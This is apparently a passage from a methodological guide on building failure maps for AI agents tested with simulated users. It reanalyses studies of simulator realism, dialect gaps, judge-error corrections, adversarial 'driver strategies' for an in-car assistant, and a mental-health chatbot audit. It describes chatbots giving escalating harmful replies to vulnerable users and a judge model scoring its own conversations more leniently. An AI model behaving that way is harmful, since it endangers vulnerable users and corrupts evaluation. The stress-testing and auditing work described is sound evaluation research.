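Chance could therefore explain about 13 of the 31 points at the hardest level. The other 18 may reflect a real difference between people and simulators, but there were only three tasks at that level, and their true average could plausibly be from 3% to 30%. If it were 30%, chance would explain almost all 31 points. The finding for moderately hard tasks is better supported, because the expected rate at the 60% level doesn't change. The agent's 39.0% with people is just below the range of roughly 40% to 80% plausible for three such tasks.

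The same estimate casts doubt on another result. When Seshadri and colleagues told the simulated customer to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different difficulty level, which they take as evidence that difficulty depends on the instructions. But about 11 would have been expected to move if they had rerun the tasks unchanged. Because each level has only three tasks with five runs each, even a simulator that behaved exactly like people would be expected to have a calibration error of nearly 10 points. The figure of 15.1 should be compared with that baseline rather than with zero.

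### A dark cell with 22 people in it

The American participants were either White speakers of Standard American English or Black speakers of African American Vernacular English, by their own description. Crossing dialect with age gives a small map of the agent's success rates with real people:

| | 18–34 | 35–54 | 55 and over | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 49.2% | 52.2% | 52.1% | 50.6% |
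| African American Vernacular English | 41.0% | 39.9% | 33.4% | 39.4% |

The 11.2-point gap between the two rows is unlikely to be due to chance. The odds of success were about 84% higher for the Standard American English speakers (p < 0.001) in a regression that also accounts for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Because race and dialect always went together in this sample, the study can't show whether the wording of the messages caused the difference.

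The worst cell has only 22 people because the researchers couldn't recruit more. Each person had four conversations, for a total of 88, which gives a 95% margin of about ±10 points if the conversations are independent. The margin would be wider if the same person's conversations tend to have similar results. This cell is clearly lower than the cell above it, since the gap is 18.7 points and the margin on that gap is about 13. It isn't clearly lower than the youngest group in its own row, because that gap is only 7.6 points, with a margin of about 13 as well.

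In Seshadri and colleagues' table, the gap between dialects widens from 8.2 points in the youngest age group to 18.7 in the oldest. They report that it grows significantly with age, but they tested the gap separately within age groups and did not test whether it differed between them (an interaction). The 10.5-point increase has a margin of error of about ±17 points, so the data are compatible with a gap that grows steeply with age and with one that stays the same.

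The comparison of countries, which covers only people aged 18 to 34, shows how differences in colour can mean very little. The agent succeeded in 49.2% of conversations with American speakers of the standard dialect, 46.2% with Indians, 43.7% with Nigerians, 43.5% with Kenyans and 41.0% with speakers of African American Vernacular English. The differences between countries were not close to significant (every p-value was above 0.49), even though a colour scale from 40% to 50% would give these five groups visibly different shades. With around 160 conversations per group, the margin of error for a difference between two groups is about 11 points, so the study couldn't have reliably detected a difference of 5 points.

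### Can a persona stand in for a group of people?

The simulated customer in the main comparison had no dialect, age or country. Seshadri and colleagues removed names and personality cues from its instructions and compared the same simulated results with each group of real people. The calibration error was 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English, so the generic simulated customer matched the second group less closely. This comparison doesn't show how well a persona written to represent that group would do.

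They tried this only for countries, by telling the simulator, for example, that its name was Ramesh and that it came from Mumbai. The agent's success rates on the 18 tasks were:

| | Customer with a local name and city | Real people, aged 18–34 |
|---|---|---|
| India | 55.6% | 46.2% |
| Kenya | 51.1% | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 47.8% | 43.7% |

All three simulated rates are too high. The label moved India's rate further from the real one, since the rate without a label was 50.0%. Yet the calibration error fell by 7.9 points for India, while it rose by 8.6 for Kenya. These changes are hard to interpret because the researchers sorted the tasks into difficulty levels again after each rerun, and chance alone would move many tasks to a different level. The researchers saw no obvious local phrases or cultural references in the conversations, so the label may have changed very little about how the simulated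 customer talked.

Models may also be better at simulating people who already write like them. *Real or Robotic* (2026) found this pattern in 100,000 pairs of conversations, each with one conversation involving a person and another with a model in the person's place. If the pattern also holds in customer service, persona labels will be least reliable for the groups whose writing differs most from a model's. These are often the groups that evaluators add to a map because they are worried about them.

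In a failure map, a label such as "older customer" describes an instruction to the model simulating the user. If the cell is dark, the agent had trouble with how the model acted on that instruction. This can reveal a real weakness, but it doesn't estimate how often the agent fails older people, who differ from one another far more than repeated runs of one persona do.

The agent's share of the blame for failures also differs between simulated and real users. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, matched for difficulty. The agent was responsible for 48.9% of the failures with simulated users. With people, the agent was responsible for only 24.5% and the user for 62.2%. A simulated customer who misstates the request spoils the test, but dealing with real customers who do so is part of the agent's job, and a good agent would notice some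 of their mistakes. Some of the human errors may come from the study itself, though, since participants were following written instructions and could misread them.

### The User-Sim Index

A larger study at Carnegie Mellon University fixes the problem with the difficulty labels. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people in the United States play the customer in all 165 of τ-bench's retail and airline tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Three separate groups of people each covered every task once. The researchers then ran the same tasks with 31 models as the customer. They based each task's difficulty on the average across all 31, so a few unlucky runs with one simulator can hardly affect the labels.

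To measure how closely a simulator resembles people, they counted features of its messages, such as the share that contain a polite phrase. For a feature with the value *M* for the model and *H* for people, the score is:

$$\frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H} \times 100$$

When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's, so it scores 2 × 15.3/(49.0 + 15.3) × 100 = 48 on this feature. The researchers average such scores within four kinds of behaviour. The User-Sim Index is the average of six numbers: these four averages, a score for task outcomes (100 minus the calibration error in points), and a score for how closely the model's ratings of the agent match people's.

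The best of the 31 simulators, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0. The three groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, which is a realistic ceiling for the simulators.

| Part of the index | DeepSeek-V3.1 | People compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 45.1 | 87.4 |
| Giving information | 86.6 | 97.9 |
| Asking for clarification | 74.5 | 88.0 |
| Reacting to errors | 87.6 | 93.5 |
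| Task outcomes | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Rating the agent | 74.3 | 97.4 |
| User-Sim Index | 76.0 | 92.7 |

Communication style accounts for 42% of the difference between the two totals and task outcomes for only 4%, though task outcomes matter most directly for a failure map because they determine its colours. A high index also doesn't guarantee accurate outcomes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a lower index of 60.3, but its calibration error was 8.1 points, the same as between groups of people, compared with 9.6 for GPT-4o and 11.9 for DeepSeek-V3.1. An evaluator who chooses a simulator by its index could easily get less accurate failure rates, so Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting the parts separately.

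### An easier customer

The simulators were too cooperative in several ways. Only 1.0% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29.0% of people's. Simulated customers gave more details at once and were quick to suggest another approach when something went wrong. GPT-4o suggested one in 19.1% of its messages, and people did in 8.4% of theirs. In one task, a customer who wants to return an air purifier is asked for a name and ZIP code. A person typed "Daiki Johnson 80273" and needed eight turns to finish the task. GPT-4o answered in full sentences, added that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three.

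The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the easiest. A map made with that simulator would show an average failure rate of 22%, compared with 36% for people. The agent did worse with four models trained to act like users or characters than it did with people, but Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the models' trouble following the task instructions rather than to greater realism.

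The human baseline also has weaknesses. GPT-5 screened the human conversations and removed those in which the participant seemed not to have followed the instructions. In a check on 51 conversations, it rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher had accepted. If it tended to reject terse or careless participants, the remaining ones would look more like the simulators than they should.

People also often disagreed with the program that decided whether a conversation had succeeded. They considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the program had marked as failures. The program may still have been right, because a customer can't see whether the agent refunded the wrong card. But even a map made entirely from conversations with real people would look quite different depending on whether it used their ratings or the program's.

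Telling the simulator to be more realistic didn't solve the problem. Using a persona based on their findings, Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty and get frustrated after errors. On 50 tasks, the share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people. The index dropped from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

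### Customers who never walk away

The participants in both studies had an assigned goal, so they couldn't lose interest in it as real customers can. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, mostly parents looking for a partner for their adult child. Of these, 793 ended in a verified payment.

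Chen stopped 374 of the conversations at up to three points each and gave a model the customer's profile and the real conversation so far. The model wrote the customer's next message, and another model sorted both this message and the real one into stages such as "resisting" and "considering". Among customers who never bought, 25.1% of the real messages showed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. Only 21.9% of the real messages showed the customer considering a purchase, compared with 40.1% of the simulated ones. For example, one real parent wrote "Busy", while the simulated parent asked how much it cost.

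For customers who bought, resistance was 16.0% in the real messages and 13.6% in the simulated ones. Chen concludes that simulators reproduce buyers well but fail with non-buyers. Part of this pattern has a simpler explanation. Suppose two customers have had identical conversations so far, but one has privately decided to leave. That customer replies "no thanks", while the other asks about the price. Even a perfect simulator has no information to distinguish the two, so it should say "no thanks" half the time in both cases. It will then resist too little when simulating the non-buyer and too much when simulating the buyer, even though its overall rate is right.

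This would explain why the simulated resistance was almost the same for both groups. It would also explain why, when Chen told the simulator that it was allowed to lose interest, the overall bias towards buying nearly disappeared but the simulator now seemed slightly too keen for non-buyers and too reluctant for buyers. Chen takes this as proof that better instructions only move the error around. It is also what one would expect from a simulator that is accurate about the population as a whole but can't tell which people will buy.

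The original simulator's overall bias and Chen's comparison of sales tactics don't depend on this argument. Weighted by how many customers actually bought, resistance made up about 23% of the real messages and 14% of the simulated ones. After a sales pitch, 45.3% of real customers' messages showed them considering a purchase, compared with 75.2% of simulated ones. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%. A simulator like this makes pitching look far more effective than it is.

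The study covers one service, and no human checked the stages the model assigned. It also compares only single messages at points where the real customer replied. A customer who stopped answering left no message to compare, so the study couldn't measure the most common way customers leave.

### Which readings survive

These studies show that a simulated failure rate can't be treated as the rate for real customers, let alone for a particular group of them. Comparisons between agents are safer, because if a simulator makes every agent look 14 points better, the differences between agents stay the same. In *GAUGE* (2026), a study of when to trust a model as a judge, changing the simulated customer from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to GPT-5.4 lowered the mean success score from 0.32 to 0.21 on one set of tests. On a larger set with 25 agents, the paper reports that the agents kept their order, although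 the ranking was much less reliable among the top 11.

This argument fails if the simulator treats the agents differently. With a simulated customer like Chen's, a pushy sales agent could beat a patient one that real customers prefer. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) describes a test in which the simulated user was deliberately made to give one agent more favourable feedback. This bias changed the agents' scores and ranks, but three existing methods for checking simulators did not detect it. Neither Seshadri and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues tested more than one agent with people, so their studies can't show whether people would rank agents in the same order as a simulator.

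A simulator can match the overall success rate and still put failures in the wrong cells of the map. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) therefore uses several scores to evaluate simulators on τ²-bench. One measures how close the success rate with simulated users comes to the 61% rate with real people. The others measure whether simulated and real conversations on the same task fail because the same party made the same kind of mistake.

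Zhou and colleagues still defend simulation as fast, repeatable and useful for comparing many models. They advise evaluators to use simulators for broad comparisons of agents, then have real people do a smaller set of tasks that covers every domain and includes easy and hard ones. They also advise reporting whether the ranking and main conclusions still hold. They find agreement between several simulators reassuring, but don't think it can replace this check when a claim is about real users.

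Even a smaller study can require hundreds of conversations. An evaluator needs roughly 380 independent conversations with each of two agents to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between their success rates, if those rates are around 60%. Seshadri and colleagues expected participants to take 35 to 40 minutes for four tasks. At that pace, 760 conversations would take about 120 hours of people's time, which is practical for the final choice between two agents but not for every cell of a large map.

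Companies that already have customers can use their records instead. Spurthi Tallam, a software engineer, proposes three checks in Hindustan Times' *When AI plays the customer*: whether the simulated customer behaves like the company's real ones, whether it reacts to the agent as they do, and whether the same version of the agent does best with both. Tallam would include dropped calls and chats that customers abandoned after one message, and split the results by language. A simulator that passes only the third check could still help a team choose between two versions, but the team would need to learn from real customers how often the chosen one fails.

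## Failures by turn: an in-car assistant and mental-health chatbots

Most of the maps so far give one verdict per conversation, so an agent that goes wrong in its first reply gets the same colour as one that goes wrong in its ninth. These failures probably need different fixes. A bad first reply suggests that the agent misunderstood the request, while a bad ninth reply may mean that it forgot something the user said earlier or gave in to pressure. Two audits from 2026 scored every turn (one user message and the reply to it), so evaluators can use turn number as one axis of the map.

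### Five ways to trip up a car assistant

In *Automated Evaluation of Multi-Turn Dialogues in In-Car Conversational Assistants* (2026), Negi and Sorokin, both affiliated with BMW, and their colleagues tested a carmaker's prototype assistant by text rather than by voice. The team ran it on six language models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-chat, DeepSeek-V3, Ministral-3-14B and Qwen3-14B. None was a leading model by the time the study appeared in September 2026.

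The simulated driver has five strategies, each designed to cause a particular failure. The last two columns show the share of conversations in which that failure occurred at least once, with the strategies and in a baseline without them.

| Strategy | What the driver does | Target failure | With strategies | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Context Confusion | Changes the subject, then returns to it | Forgets what the driver said | 50.3% | 23.0% |
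| Ambiguity Injection | Makes a request with several possible meanings | Doesn't resolve the ambiguity | 50.7% | 12.0% |
| Constraint Stacking | Adds conditions bit by bit | Misses a condition | 88.4% | 44.4% |
| Safety Probe | Asks for something dangerous or distracting | Violates safety | 26.7% | 2.5% |
| Planning Challenge | Asks for at least three stops on a tight schedule | Plans badly | 62.3% | 0.6% |

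The test is a closed loop, because each message depends on how the assistant handled the previous one:

1. A language model works out the driver's goals from an opening line, such as "Plan a route with a charging stop and dinner before 8pm".
2. The simulated driver sends a message and the assistant replies.
3. A judge model compares the reply with the goals and the conversation so far, and labels any failures.
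4. The program drops every strategy whose target failure has just occurred, so that later messages look for other failures.
5. The simulated driver picks one of the remaining strategies and writes the next message.

The loop ends after 8 or 10 turns, or earlier if every goal is settled and at least half the turns have been used. The judge then gives the whole conversation 0, 1 or 2 points for each of four qualities, such as safety. The final score is the average of the four marks, each divided by two, and the share of goals the assistant completed, with all five weighted equally. A conversation fails if it scores below 0.75.

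A conversation can therefore pass despite some bad turns. If the assistant gets full marks for two qualities, half marks for the other two and completes three-quarters of the goals, it scores (1 + 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.75)/5 = 0.75, which is just enough to pass. In the baseline, 44.4% of conversations contained a missed condition, but only 19.2% failed overall.

With the strategies, 82.7% of conversations failed. The baseline used the same simulator and judge, but its driver was neutral and had no strategies. Each method ran for 144 hours, which was enough for 2,895 conversations with strategies and 5,655 without. The strategies exposed 2,394 distinct failing conversations, compared with 1,084 for the baseline, so they found failures more efficiently. Ordinary drivers don't set out to confuse the assistant, so the 82.7% isn't an estimate of how often it would fail them.

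### Intended and collateral failures

A map of strategies against types of failure would show whether each strategy causes the failure it is meant to cause. Negi and colleagues don't publish the full grid, but they report that Planning Challenge triggered its target failure in 44.9% of cases and Constraint Stacking in 43.0%, the highest rates among the five strategies. Safety Probe most often led to unjustified refusals (48.1%) instead of safety violations. All five strategies also caused many failures other than the intended one (over 61%).

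The study doesn't define what these percentages are shares of. They can't be shares of all failures after a Planning Challenge, because the intended (44.9%) and collateral (61%) figures add up to more than 100%. They could be shares of the times the driver used a strategy, since one reply can contain several failures. In that case, at least 6% of Planning Challenges caused both kinds (44.9 + 61 − 100). They could also be shares of the conversations in which the driver used the strategy. Under the first reading, a strategy that works 45% of the time and gets three independent tries would succeed in 83% of conversations (1 − 0.55³), compared with 45% under the second.

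The loop also makes the strategies look less effective than they are. It drops a strategy as soon as its target failure occurs, even if a different strategy caused the failure. If the assistant misses a condition while answering a Planning Challenge, for example, the driver can no longer use Constraint Stacking, which it may not have tried yet. Dropping strategies this way is sensible for finding many kinds of failure quickly, but it means the driver uses each strategy only in conversations where its target failure hasn't yet occurred. Those tend to be conversations where the assistant is good at avoiding that failure.

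Some of the intended failures would have happened without the strategy, since 44.4% of baseline conversations also had a missed condition. Planning failures were about 100 times as common with the strategies as without them, so nearly all of those failures came from the change in the driver's behaviour. But the baseline driver may rarely have asked for three stops on a tight schedule, so this doesn't show that the assistant plans worse under pressure. Evaluators could measure each strategy's effect by randomly assigning one strategy to each conversation, keeping it throughout, and comparing the results with those of a driver who has the same goals but no strategy.

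A type of failure can also occur in more conversations while making up a smaller share of all failures. Forgetting the context occurred in 23.0% of conversations in the baseline and 50.3% with the strategies, but its share of all failures fell from 17.3% to 10.7%. Its share fell because the total number of failures rose faster, from about 2.1 to 7.3 per conversation.

### Why most failures can come early

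Negi and colleagues report that 75.2% of the baseline's failures occurred in early turns, while failures with the strategies were spread more evenly. Early turns offer more opportunities to fail because some conversations end before the eighth turn, so the percentage alone doesn't show that the assistant does worst at the start of an ordinary conversation.

Suppose that 1,000 conversations all last at least four turns, then gradually end, and that the assistant fails in 10% of replies throughout:

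| Turn | Conversations that reached it | Failures | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 (each) | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 5 | 600 | 60 | 10% |
| 6 | 400 | 40 | 10% |
| 7 | 200 | 20 | 10% |
| 8 | 100 | 10 | 10% |

The first four turns contain 400 of the 530 failures, or 75%, even though the assistant is no worse early on than later. A map with a turn axis should therefore show the failures at turn *t* divided by the number of conversations that reached turn *t*. Negi and colleagues don't report how many conversations reached each turn or where "early" ends, so we can't tell from the 75.2% whether the assistant's replies got better or worse as conversations went on. The comparison with the strategies has a similar problem, because those conversations could last ten turns instead of eight. If failures were equally common in all turns and every conversation ran to its limit, the first four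 turns would contain 50% of the failures in the eight-turn conversations and 40% in the ten-turn ones.

If the map shows only the first failure in each conversation, the rate at each turn should leave out conversations that failed earlier. This rate is called the hazard, the chance of failing at turn *t* after getting that far without a failure. Small hazards add up over a conversation, so at 10% per turn, 57% of eight-turn conversations would contain at least one failure (1 − 0.9⁸).

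Even with the right denominator, late turns aren't fully comparable with early ones. When conversations end as soon as the goals are settled, those that continue tend to have harder requests, so the failure rate can rise from turn to turn even if the assistant would answer any given request equally well at any point. To find out whether length itself causes failures, evaluators could give the assistant the same request at turn 2 in some conversations and at turn 8 in others.

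### When the judge is stricter with one persona

All of these counts depend on the judge. To choose one, Negi and colleagues had 12 people rate 37 conversations and compared six models' ratings with theirs. They chose GPT-5-mini, which gave exactly the same rating as a person 76.7% of the time. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement with the human raters was 0.68, slightly above the 0.65 among the raters themselves.

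The judge's pass-or-fail verdicts had an F1 score of 0.94 against the majority verdict of the raters. The F1 score combines the share of flagged conversations that are failures with the share of failures that the judge flags. Even a poor judge can have a high F1 score when failures are common. The 37 conversations came from the version of the test with strategies, where 82.7% failed. If the same share of the 37 were failures and "fail" was the verdict being scored, a judge that marked every conversation as a failure would have an F1 of 2 × 0.827/1.827 = 0.91.

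Only about 6 of the 37 conversations would then have been good. Even if the judge passed all 6, its true false-alarm rate could be as high as 39% (one-sided 95% upper bound). That rate matters a lot in a failure map because good conversations usually outnumber bad ones.

Suppose the agent fails 20% of conversations with each of two personas. The judge catches 90% of the failures in both cases, but it wrongly fails 5% of good conversations with the first persona and 20% with the second, perhaps because the second customer sounds dissatisfied. The map would show:

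- first persona: 0.90 × 20% + 0.05 × 80% = 22%
- second persona: 0.90 × 20% + 0.20 × 80% = 34%

The second cell is 12 points darker, although the agent did equally well in both. More runs with the same judge won't remove this gap.

### Correcting for the judge

If *π* is the true failure rate, *s* is the share of failures the judge catches and *f* is the share of good runs it wrongly fails, the judge's failure rate *p* follows the relation that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) uses, in slightly different notation. Solving it for *π* gives the correction:

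$$p = s\pi + f(1-\pi), \qquad \pi = \frac{p-f}{s-f}$$

The correction gives (0.22 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05) = 20% for the first persona and (0.34 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20) = 20% for the second. It is called the Rogan–Gladen estimator and dates from 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this estimator for language-model judges, with *s* and *f* estimated from runs that people have also labelled.

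Both rates have to come from the cell being corrected, or at least from similar conversations. A single false-alarm rate estimated from an equal mix of the two personas would be 12.5%. The corrected rates would then be 12% and 28%, so the false gap would grow from 12 points to about 15. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a study of AI-written peer reviews, researchers measured a judge's errors on 164 pairs of review comments and applied the correction to 65,704 pairs. The paper lists as a limitation its assumption that the judge is equally reliable on all of them.

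The correction also widens the margin of error. Dividing by *s* − *f* = 0.70 increases the noise by a factor of 1.4, and the uncertainty in *s* and *f* adds to it. With a judge that catches 60% of failures and wrongly fails 40% of good runs, the factor would be 5. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that intervals can become much wider when *s* − *f* is small.

For a single cell, correcting the judge's verdicts can give a less precise estimate than ignoring the judge. If people label 50 random conversations with the second persona, their labels alone give the failure rate to within about 11 points. If the evaluator uses those labels only to estimate *s* and *f*, and then corrects the judge's verdicts, the margin is about 15 points no matter how many more runs the judge scores.

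A method called PPI++ makes better use of the same labels. It starts with the failure rate according to people and adjusts it by a fraction λ of the difference between the judge's rates on all runs and on the labelled ones:

$$\hat\pi = \text{people's rate} + \lambda\,(\text{judge's rate on all runs} - \text{judge's rate on labelled runs})$$

Suppose people mark 12 of the 50 conversations as failures (24%), while the judge marks 19 of them (38%) and 34% of all runs. The labelled sample was then probably a little harder than average. With λ = 0.5, which is almost exactly the best choice here, the estimate is 24 + 0.5 × (34 − 38) = 22%. With many judged runs, the margin falls from 11 points to about 9, a modest gain because this judge makes many mistakes. The Rogan–Gladen correction is more useful when evaluators already have a large set of labels from another agent, but they then have to assume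 that the judge makes the same mistakes with both agents.

No formula can recover the failure rate of a cell where the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for agents that carry out transactions with real users. The judge detected only about a fifth of the failure patterns that people found, and in one batch it reported a failure rate of 0%. With no false alarms, the correction turns 0% into 0/*s* = 0%, however many failures the judge misses. If a judge catches one failure in five and the agent fails 10% of the time, each run has a 2% chance of being flagged, and all 50 runs in a cell would go unflagged 36% of the time (0.98⁵⁰). Evaluators should therefore have people read some conversations from the pale cells as well as the dark ones.

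### Thirty vulnerable users and nine chatbots

Judge errors matter even more when experts disagree about what counts as a failure, as they do for conversations about mental health. In *Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) built an audit called SIM-VAIL to find replies that seem supportive but can make a psychiatric problem worse. For example, a user with obsessive–compulsive disorder (OCD) asks whether something is contaminated, and the chatbot reassures them. The brief relief encourages the user to ask again, which keeps the compulsion going.

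The simulated users combine five vulnerabilities (depression, psychosis, mania, OCD and insecure attachment) with six intents:

- getting a belief confirmed
- getting permission for something risky
- seeking reassurance or avoiding a fear
- becoming emotionally dependent on the chatbot
- playing down symptoms
- glorifying symptoms

Each of the 30 resulting profiles talked three times with each of nine chatbots, for a total of 810 conversations. The chatbots date from 2025 or earlier and include GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4. A judge model rated each conversation from 1 to 10 on 39 dimensions, and the analysis uses the 13 that concern mental-health risk. The main one is overall concerning behaviour. Because it is rated on a scale, the cells show an average score rather than a failure rate.

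The number of conversations per cell depends on which version of the map a reader looks at:

| One cell contains | Cells | Conversations per cell |
|---|---|---|
| One profile with one chatbot | 270 | 3 |
| One intent with one chatbot | 54 | 15 |
| One vulnerability with one chatbot | 45 | 18 |
| One profile, all chatbots | 30 | 27 |
| One chatbot, all profiles | 9 | 90 |

Replies were rated most concerning for simulated users with psychosis or mania and least concerning for those with OCD. Among user intents, glorifying symptoms and seeking dependence led to the most concerning replies, and seeking reassurance led to the least concerning. The interaction between condition and intent was also significant (p < 0.001). Users with OCD generally got fairly safe replies, except when they sought dependence or permission for something risky. Concerning replies were especially likely when depressed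 users glorified their symptoms and when manic users played theirs down.

The map of 30 profiles averages over chatbots that behaved quite differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest scores and Grok-4 the highest, and both Grok models became much more concerning with manic users than most other chatbots did. A company that wants to know where its own chatbot fails has to use the cells with 3 conversations each, which are much less precise.

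Even 27 conversations can't establish much about depressed users who glorify their symptoms, because all of them start from the same written profile. An unusually provocative phrase in that profile could darken the whole cell. In slides from March 2026, Weilnhammer and colleagues report a reliability of 0.90 for the average of three repeats, which implies a correlation of about 0.75 between any two of them. Running three different descriptions of each kind of user once per chatbot would take the same 810 conversations and show how much the wording matters.

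To check the judge, 27 doctors rated 375 single turns without seeing its scores. Their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.49, while the ratings of two doctors who saw the same turn correlated at 0.41. The judge therefore agreed with a doctor about as well as another doctor did, but neither agreement is close. This is a problem for the corrections in the previous section, which treat human labels as the truth. If two doctors often disagree about whether a reply is harmful, the judge's false-alarm rate depends on which doctor provides the labels.

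### Does the risk build up over a conversation?

Weilnhammer and colleagues also scored each of the 6,329 turns. Concerning behaviour tended to increase as conversations went on, more steeply with manic and psychotic users than with the others. They conclude that single-message tests miss much of the risk.

A judge scored each turn after seeing only the user's message and the chatbot's reply, so that the score would reflect the chatbot's immediate behaviour and not the growing conversation. This makes the turns easier to compare, but the judge can't tell whether a reassuring reply is the first or the sixth. In the OCD example, repetition causes the harm, so the scores could miss some of the build-up that the audit is meant to detect.

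Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged single turns, but it also played the users and was one of the nine chatbots tested. When the researchers had four models rate their own and one another's conversations, each rated its own 0.9 points lower on average than the other three did. The researchers write that the audit avoided this problem because none of its main judges was also a test subject. That is true of Claude Opus 4.5, which scored whole conversations and also gave Sonnet 4.5 the lowest risk score, but not of Sonnet 4.5, which scored the individual turns. Sonnet 4.5's own curve may therefore look too flat or too low.

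Early endings are a bigger problem for the turn axis. The model playing the user could stop as soon as it judged that the audit had achieved its purpose, and at most 44 of the 810 conversations ran for the full ten turns. To sort the conversations into types, the researchers filled in the missing turns by repeating each conversation's last score. These copies make up 1,771 of the 8,100 turns in that analysis (22%).

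Dividing by the number of conversations that reached each turn wouldn't solve this. Suppose 40 of 100 chatbot conversations reach a score of 8 at turn 5 and the simulated user stops them, while the other 60 continue with a score of 3. At turn 6, the average of the remaining conversations is 3, so the danger seems to have passed. Repeating the last score of the stopped conversations gives an average of 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 3 = 5, but this assumes that none of the 40 chatbots would have recovered, which can only be tested by continuing those conversations.

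A reviewer for *Nature Medicine*, which published the study in August 2026, made a similar objection. According to the journal's *Peer Review File*, the reviewer asked whether chatbots might eventually have calmed things down if the conversations hadn't stopped early. The researchers extended 766 conversations to ten turns. The average score for a whole conversation rose by 0.23 points on the ten-point scale, and 83.5% of conversations kept the same type. This is good evidence that early stopping didn't create the general pattern, although about one conversation in six changed type. The reviewer also pointed out that some real users exchange thousands of messages with a chatbot, and the researchers agreed that their study was a short-term audit.

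The four types are low risk, gradual escalation, early escalation and recovery. An algorithm grouped the conversations by how their scores changed over time. Four groups fitted the data only slightly better than three, with silhouette scores of 0.32 and 0.31. The silhouette score measures how clearly groups are separated and has a maximum of 1. The types are therefore convenient descriptions, and many conversations probably fall between them.

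Another map shows the average number of turns each profile took to get a reply scoring at least 5, counting conversations that never reached 5 as 10 turns. If half of one profile's conversations reach 5 at turn 2 and the rest never do, its average is (2 + 10)/2 = 6. A profile whose conversations all reach 5 at turn 6 has the same average. Their cells would have the same colour, although the first profile needs a quick response to an early danger and the second fails in every conversation. A curve showing the share of conversations that have reached 5 by each turn would distinguish them.

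### Changing a single message

A rising score doesn't show whether the chatbot or the simulated user is responsible, because the chatbot's replies may be getting worse only because the user keeps pushing with worse requests. To test this, Weilnhammer and colleagues took about 500 conversations and found the first reply in each that scored at least 7. In one experiment, they rewrote the user's message just before that reply to make the user calmer and more open to help, then had the chatbot answer again. The new replies were much less concerning.

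In the other experiment, they kept the user's message but replaced the chatbot's bad reply with a safer one, then let both sides continue. The chatbot's next reply scored 0.68 points lower than when the conversation continued from the original reply. Five turns later, the difference was still 0.42. The apparent narrowing could be due to chance, but five turns are too few to show that the benefit lasts.

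Comparing each changed conversation with an unchanged copy largely rules out regression to the mean. It also helps distinguish whether the chatbots were influenced by their own earlier replies or only by the user's latest message, which the rising curve can't do. If only the latest message mattered, replacing an earlier reply should have made no difference unless it changed what the user said next. The simulated users did push slightly less after the safer reply, by 0.12 points, so some of the benefit may have come from that. To measure the chatbot's part alone, the researchers would have to give both copies the same user messages after the replaced reply.

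## From a failing cell to its cause: TED, spectrum analysis and ProbeAgent

Weilnhammer and colleagues could test a cause by replacing a single message because they had already identified the bad reply. A dark cell in a failure map, however, may contain dozens of long conversations, and its colour shows only how many failed. Researchers have developed methods that describe the errors, find the steps that occur mainly in failed runs, or check whether an error recurs in new tasks. Each of these gives stronger evidence about the cause than the one before it.

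### A checklist for every task

*Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (Chong, Abichandani and colleagues, 2026) presents TED, a method developed at the software company SAP and Stanford University. TED has two persona templates for its simulated users, and both fit any task. The expert answers clearly and precisely, giving only what the current step needs. The non-expert is casual and vague, and its template includes the rule "NEVER provide COMPLETE instructions". As with PayPal's vague customers, even a good agent might never get a detail it needs. The researchers read 16 conversations of each kind and found that the simulated user had skipped or broken its instructions in one expert conversation and two non-expert ones.

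TED splits each task into grading notes, which are short statements of what the agent should do. A judge model marks which notes the agent has met, and progress is the share of notes met. In one task, the agent must find out which city the user is in while the phone is in low battery mode. Two of the seven notes require it to turn on the WiFi, and one of these adds that it must first switch off low battery mode. An agent that doesn't turn on the WiFi fails both notes and loses 2/7 of its progress, or 29 points, for one mistake. The judge gets only the record of the conversation and the tool calls, so it can't detect when a change never reached the database.

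Two other measures take account of turns. Progress per turn is the final progress divided by the number of turns needed to reach it. The second is the area under the curve of progress against turns, which is larger when progress comes early. The published scores are consistent with measuring this area from turn 1 and scaling it so that finishing everything in that turn scores 1.

Suppose a conversation can last eight turns, and an agent meets three of four notes in turn 1 and the last in turn 5. Its progress per turn is 1/5 = 0.20, and its area is:

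$$\frac{3 \times 0.75 + 0.875 + 3 \times 1}{7} = 0.875$$

Mistral NeMo scored about this much (0.88) on a task in which the user wanted to know about an upcoming reminder. GPT-5 took the same number of turns but scored only 0.61, because it asked questions before searching. The area measure therefore gives higher scores to agents that act before asking. Acting first is harmless when an agent is looking up a reminder, but it could do harm when the agent is cancelling flights.

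### Who struggles with vague users?

Chong and colleagues ran 21 airline tasks from τ²-bench 20 times with each type of user. The table gives average progress over all runs, and the area for the best of the 20 runs.
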